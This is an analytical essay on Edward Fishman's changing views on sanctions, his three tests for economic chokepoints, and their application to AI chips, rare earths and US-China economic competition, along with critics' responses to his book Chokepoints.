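Fishman has argued since 2017 that the United States should plan for economic conflict as carefully as it plans for war. His view of how freely presidents should use economic weapons has changed. In 2017 he compared people who wanted fewer sanctions to the workers who smashed textile machines in the Industrial Revolution. By 2026 he wanted Congress to expand the parts of the economy that presidents cannot sanction without its approval.

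### How his argument changed

The comparison with the machine-breakers comes from *Even Smarter Sanctions*, Fishman's October 2017 article in *Foreign Affairs*, which responded to Jacob Lew's warning about the overuse of sanctions. Fishman found Lew's logic compelling but thought the warning came too late, because China and Russia were already using economic pressure and American politicians liked sanctions too much to give them up.

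He wanted officials to ask four questions before imposing sanctions. Does the target depend enough on foreign trade or finance to be hurt? How would the harm change its policy? Will the coalition hold together? And can the target's leaders give in without destroying themselves? He thought North Korea's leaders could not, since Kim Jong Un had staked his legitimacy on nuclear weapons. He also urged Washington to look for foreign components in American aircraft and medicines that a hostile government might withhold. Eight years later, China used rare earths as that kind of leverage.

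Fishman argued more broadly in 2017 that sanctions work best as a deterrent. He said the 2014 measures had helped keep Russia from conquering more of eastern Ukraine, seizing a land bridge to Crimea or overthrowing the government in Kyiv. In 2022 Russia attempted all three and succeeded in the first two. The sanctions may still have restrained Moscow in 2015, but the effect didn't last.

He was already less confident by 2020. In a Lawfare essay that year, he wrote that President Trump's "maximum pressure" campaigns had shown that sanctions were not a sure solution. He now thought better planning would not be enough without a theory of how sanctions work.

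After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Fishman took up a more practical problem, how to reduce Russia's oil income without raising fuel prices everywhere. That May, he and the Tufts historian Chris Miller proposed a price cap in *The Right Way to Sanction Russian Energy*. Russia was exporting almost 8 million barrels of crude and refined products a day. At $70 a barrel, for example, 8 million barrels would earn it $560 million. If an embargo removed 2 million barrels and the shortage pushed the price to $95, Russia would earn slightly more, $570 million. A $50 cap would reduce its income to $400 million while keeping all 8 million barrels on the market.

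Fishman and Miller wanted to enforce the cap by threatening sanctions against any shipper, insurer, port or bank that handled oil sold above it. They expected India and Turkey to comply quietly because both would get cheaper oil. That December, the G7 and its partners adopted a cap of $60 a barrel, but they enforced it mainly by restricting Western shipping and insurance. Fishman and Miller's article cites price levels that an oil trader and an energy expert had already suggested, so the idea was not theirs alone.

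By February 2023 the ruble had recovered and Russia's banks had stabilized. In *A Tool of Attrition* (2023), Fishman called sanctions "more of a marathon than a sprint" and said their long-term prospects looked much better than their short-term results. He has since said that Western policy generally shifted from trying to change President Putin's mind to wearing down Russia's military industry.

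*Chokepoints*, which Portfolio published on February 25, 2025, is a single history of these campaigns, covering Iran, Russia after Crimea, China's access to advanced chips, and Russia after the 2022 invasion. Its main theoretical addition is what Fishman calls an "impossible trinity". Countries want to trade freely, compete for power and feel economically secure, but he thinks they can have only two of the three. He explained it in the Brussels Economic Security Review's *Edward Fishman on the evolution of economic statecraft* (2026). During the Cold War, the West and the Soviet Union were rivals but traded little, so neither had much to fear from the other's economic weapons. In the 1990s, trade grew as the rivalry faded. Now the rivalry is back and the trade remains, so governments feel exposed.

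Six weeks after the book came out, Fishman published *How Trump Could Dethrone the Dollar* (2025) with Gautam Jain, a finance specialist, and Richard Nephew, a former State Department sanctions official. They called Trump's erratic use of tariffs and other economic weapons, combined with his attacks on the rule of law, the greatest threat so far to the dollar's reserve status. Fishman sounded calmer by January 2026, when he told the Goldman Sachs Global Institute that the dollar was highly likely to remain dominant.

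In *How to Fight an Economic War* (2026), published in the May/June issue of *Foreign Affairs*, Fishman proposed legal limits on sanctions. He wrote that every president this century has imposed sanctions at about twice the rate of his predecessor, whatever they said about restraint. Existing law limits sanctions on food, medicine and informational materials. Fishman would have Congress protect more sectors and restrict the president's power to sanction treaty allies. This proposal is closer to Lew's position than Fishman was willing to go in 2017, although he still doubts that presidents will restrain themselves.

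### Three tests for a chokepoint

In the same essay, Fishman set three conditions for a true chokepoint:

- One country, or a coalition of close allies, has a dominant share of the market.
- Buyers cannot find substitutes in the short term.
- The holder can do serious harm to a target while suffering little itself.

For each test, he gives an example that fails it. Trump's tariffs fail the first test because the United States takes only about 13 percent of the world's imports, and a country shut out of it can sell elsewhere. Medical masks fail the second. China supplied roughly three-quarters of America's masks in January 2020, but American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year. Tariffs on Canada fail the third. Canada sends more than 75 percent of its exports to the United States and can't quickly redirect them, but one economist estimated that a 25 percent tariff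 would cost American households about $700 each.

The third test is the hardest to apply in advance. In 2026 Iran kept other countries' tankers away from the Strait of Hormuz by hitting a few ships with cheap drones and missiles, while its own oil still sailed through. Analysts had assumed that Iran would not close the strait, because it would have to lay mines and would block its own oil exports.

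### Do advanced AI chips pass?

Advanced chips for training and running AI systems meet the first two tests fairly well, but whether they meet the third is less certain. Fishman often compares these chips with rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, cars and weapons.

| Test | AI chips, held by the US and its allies | Rare earths, held by China |
|---|---|---|
| Market share | Nvidia has more than 85 percent | About 90 percent of refining |
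| Time to replace | US output was 25 times China's in 2025 | Two to five years, by various estimates |
| Cost to the holder | Almost 40 percent of US chipmakers' revenue under a full high-tech ban | At most about $3.4 billion a year in exports |

Nvidia, an American company, designs chips but does not make them. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of them, using machines from the Dutch firm ASML and American suppliers such as Applied Materials. Washington therefore shares control of this chokepoint with its allies, which still fits Fishman's definition. If Taiwan or the Netherlands stopped cooperating, the American position would be much weaker than Nvidia's market share suggests.

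Fishman and Julian Gewirtz (2025) reported the 25-fold gap in output in *How to Win the Economic War with China*, and the figure presumably counts chips made abroad for American companies. They also reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had delayed a model because it could not get enough chips. Both facts suggest that China could not replace American chips quickly in 2025, but they don't show how long that will last. China has put hundreds of billions of dollars into its chip industry, and Fishman did not estimate in either essay when it might catch up. He said only that America's strongest chokepoints are "far harder to overcome" than China's.

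Fishman's evidence on cost is stronger for rare earths than for chips. He cites US Geological Survey researchers who estimate that losing 30 percent of the supply of the rare earth neodymium would cut American GDP by 2.2 percent, or more than $600 billion. China would give up a few billion dollars in sales to cause that loss. The chip figure in the table comes from the Boston Consulting Group analysis he cited in 2022 and assumes a complete ban. Controls on only the most advanced chips should cost much less, but Nvidia and equipment makers such as ASML still lose sales in a very large market. The claim that the controls hurt China far more is plausible but unproven, because no one has yet compared those losses with the harm to China.

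### What he has said about the chip controls

Fishman describes the controls as attrition, meant to preserve an American lead in chips and AI whatever else China does, so Beijing cannot get them lifted by changing a particular policy. He told the Brussels Economic Security Review in January 2026 that this broke with the thinking he knew in government. Officials then insisted that sanctions had to aim at a change in behavior, and they would have "shot down" anyone who wanted to hold back a country's economy for its own sake. He dates the change to the tariffs and export controls of Trump's first term. He added that the United States has to invest at home as well as restrict exports, because a technology race also depends on how fast the leader moves.

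Enforcement is a weakness of export controls. Banks learned to take financial sanctions seriously after penalties such as the one against BNP Paribas, but Fishman told Goldman Sachs that no technology company had faced anything comparable for breaking export controls. He wondered whether some technology companies had become so large and strategically important that no realistic fine would change their conduct. Chips also pass through many suppliers and resellers, any of whom might divert them.

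Fishman has not taken a side on whether to sell more chips to China. In his 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, he described two camps in the Trump administration. One wanted tighter limits to slow China's AI progress, while the other wanted to sell more chips so that China would become "addicted" to them, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put it. Fishman saw some logic in both positions. If Washington wants to deter an invasion of Taiwan, it should let China grow dependent and threaten to cut off supplies in a crisis. If it wants to weaken China's military before any invasion, it should restrict sales now.

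That distinction is useful, but Fishman leaves the hardest decision to others. A chip sold to build dependence can also train an AI model that helps China's military. He does object to tightening controls gradually, because each step gives the target time to adapt. Russia, for example, has adapted so thoroughly that one of its leading universities now offers a master's degree in sanctions evasion.

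He has said less about AI itself. In January 2026 he suggested that if one laboratory achieved artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, before its competitors, its models could become a powerful chokepoint. In *Foreign Affairs* that year, he wrote that American models could give Washington another chokepoint if global business came to depend on them. Both remarks are about national power rather than the safety of AI systems. Today's models probably don't meet his first condition, since several companies, some of them Chinese, offer capable ones.

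### China's counter-measures

When Trump imposed tariffs and export controls on China in 2018, China responded mainly with tariffs of its own. Fishman considers that a losing strategy, because China buys much less from the United States than it sells there. China then built the laws and agencies it needed to use its own chokepoints.

In April 2025, Beijing answered Trump's new tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, and U.S. tariffs on Chinese goods soon reached 145 percent. Ford temporarily closed a plant that makes the Explorer, and Washington scaled back the tariffs in return for China suspending its restrictions. Later that year, the Commerce Department tightened its export controls, and China announced a plan to restrict products containing its rare earths anywhere in the world. Washington withdrew its new rules and began to ease limits on sales of Nvidia's AI chips. Trump and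 Xi Jinping met on October 30 and agreed to a one-year truce.

Three weeks later Fishman and Gewirtz, a historian of China who served in the Biden administration, wrote that Beijing had gained the upper hand. They thought the United States would need three to five years to break China's hold on rare earths, even in the best case. But they listed measures that Beijing still feared, including limits on older Nvidia chips, cloud computing and chip-design software. They also pointed out that the United States had not completely cut any major Chinese company off from the dollar, though China settled about two-thirds of its foreign trade in dollars.

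Fishman disagrees with the economist Adam Posen, who argued in April 2025 that China could outdo any American escalation and that Washington should seek détente until it was less dependent on Chinese goods. Fishman's counterexample is ZTE, a Chinese telecom company that nearly collapsed in 2018 when the United States cut off its supply of American parts. The case shows how much damage chip controls can do to one company. It is weaker evidence about a wider conflict, because China had not yet built up its economic weapons, and Trump gave ZTE a reprieve at Xi's request. Fishman thinks America's main weakness is its low tolerance for economic pain. He suggests reducing the country's dependence on oil and doing more to win public support before a conflict.

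### The CFR task force

A bipartisan CFR task force addressed some of the same problems in Muzinich, Raimondo and colleagues' *U.S. Economic Security* (2025). The work was part of an initiative at the center Fishman now directs, but the report came out in November 2025, two months before CFR announced his appointment. A former deputy Treasury secretary, a former commerce secretary and the head of Lockheed Martin chaired the task force. Members endorsed the report's general direction but not necessarily every point, so its advice represents the group as a whole.

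The group advised the government to bring production of critical semiconductor inputs and components to the United States, according to *CFR Task Force Outlines Economic Security Plan*. It worried most about too little private capital in strategic areas and too much reliance on supply chains in unfriendly countries, Axios reported in *Government needs to intervene to support tech sector, bipartisan group says* (2025). AI already had the capital, and the project's director, Jonathan Hillman, said in *The Economic Security Challenge, With Jonathan Hillman* that the remaining problem was supply-chain risk. On export controls, the group's summary called for more technical expertise in government and close work with companies, which would address part of the enforcement gap that Fishman described.

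### Three possible futures

Fishman wrote about more than the contest with China in *The Age of Economic Warfare*, a 2026 essay for CFR. He thinks the economic order of the 1990s is breaking up and that one of three others could replace it.

The first is managed globalization, or "Globalization 2.0". Countries would keep trading widely but agree on limits to sanctions, tariffs and export controls, somewhat as the Geneva Conventions limit conduct in war. This would disrupt business least, but Fishman considers it the hardest to achieve, because the United States and China would have to reach an agreement after years of failing to, and American presidents would have to give up a favorite tool.

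In the second, the world divides into competing blocs. The United States and other democracies might trade heavily with one another and less with China and its partners, or the blocs might follow regional lines. Fishman accepts that this would be less efficient, but argues that a large enough bloc could still prosper. His evidence is that America's strongest decades of growth came during the Cold War. That growth also had other causes, including postwar reconstruction, so it shows only that an economy can grow in a world divided into blocs, not that the division causes growth.

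The third is pure transactionalism, in which great powers strike whatever bilateral deals their leverage allows. Fishman sees this as closest to Trump's approach. The United States might win most negotiations, but even Canada, Germany and Japan would then have reason to build payment systems outside the dollar and avoid American technology. He also fears that countries that can't rely on trade for markets and resources would be more tempted to take them by force.

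In *Foreign Affairs*, Fishman called for an "economic security alliance" to build shared supplies of medicines, critical minerals and clean-energy technology. He wants enough alternative capacity that allies could expand production in a crisis, rather than a replacement for every Chinese product, which would be slow and very expensive. The plan depends on allies trusting Washington, and Fishman says the Trump administration has damaged that trust.

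### How critics received *Chokepoints*

*Chokepoints* made *The New York Times*'s hardcover nonfiction bestseller list of March 16, 2025, and the shortlist for the *Financial Times* business book award that September. *The Economist*, the *Financial Times*, Bloomberg and NPR named it among the year's best books. According to Fishman's CFR biography, publishers are translating it into more than half a dozen languages.

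Reviewers generally admired the reporting and storytelling but disagreed more about what the history proves. In *Business Economics*, the Dartmouth political scientist Michael Mastanduno called the book "excellent and ambitious" but found that economic weapons had a disappointing record of turning economic harm into political influence. Chris Clague made a similar point in "Sanctions: Failure by Other Means", published in *Survival*.

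Fishman answers that officials have often used sanctions badly, and that changing a government's policy is only one possible aim. The second point is fair, but it can make failure hard to recognize. If sanctions on Russia don't end the war, a defender can say they were meant to weaken Russia's army. Measures meant to weaken a country therefore need their own test. For chip controls, the test would be whether Chinese AI is further behind than it would have been without them, and counting chips is not enough to determine that.

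Another objection is that heavy use of chokepoints drives other countries to replace them. The historian Quinn Slobodian argued in *The New York Review of Books* in June 2026 that this was already happening, that some allies had grown more skeptical of American economic warfare, and that Fishman had not fully judged the consequences.

Fishman accepts much of this. He has written that the 2014 Russia sanctions, which he helped create, spurred China to build its own payment systems, the main one being CIPS, which now has about 1,700 participating institutions. European governments are also paying for alternatives to American cloud services, even though Washington has never used those services as a weapon. But he sees China's payment network as insurance for a crisis rather than a replacement for the dollar. He also points out that the dollar's share of international payments rose in the three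 years after the G7 froze Russia's reserves, while the shares of the euro, pound and yen fell. He attributes this to the allies acting together, which meant their currencies looked no safer than the dollar. That supports his case for coordination but offers little evidence of what happens when Washington acts alone.

Another problem is that Fishman is judging policies he worked on as an official. Max Harris, reviewing the book for the *Financial Times*, thought Fishman had "erased himself too thoroughly" from events in which he took part and too rarely gave his own opinion. That makes it harder for readers to see where his experience shaped the account. Fishman has been more direct in interviews, notably in criticizing Obama's restraint toward Russia. He faults a program he worked on for using too little pressure, but he still believes in economic pressure as a tool.
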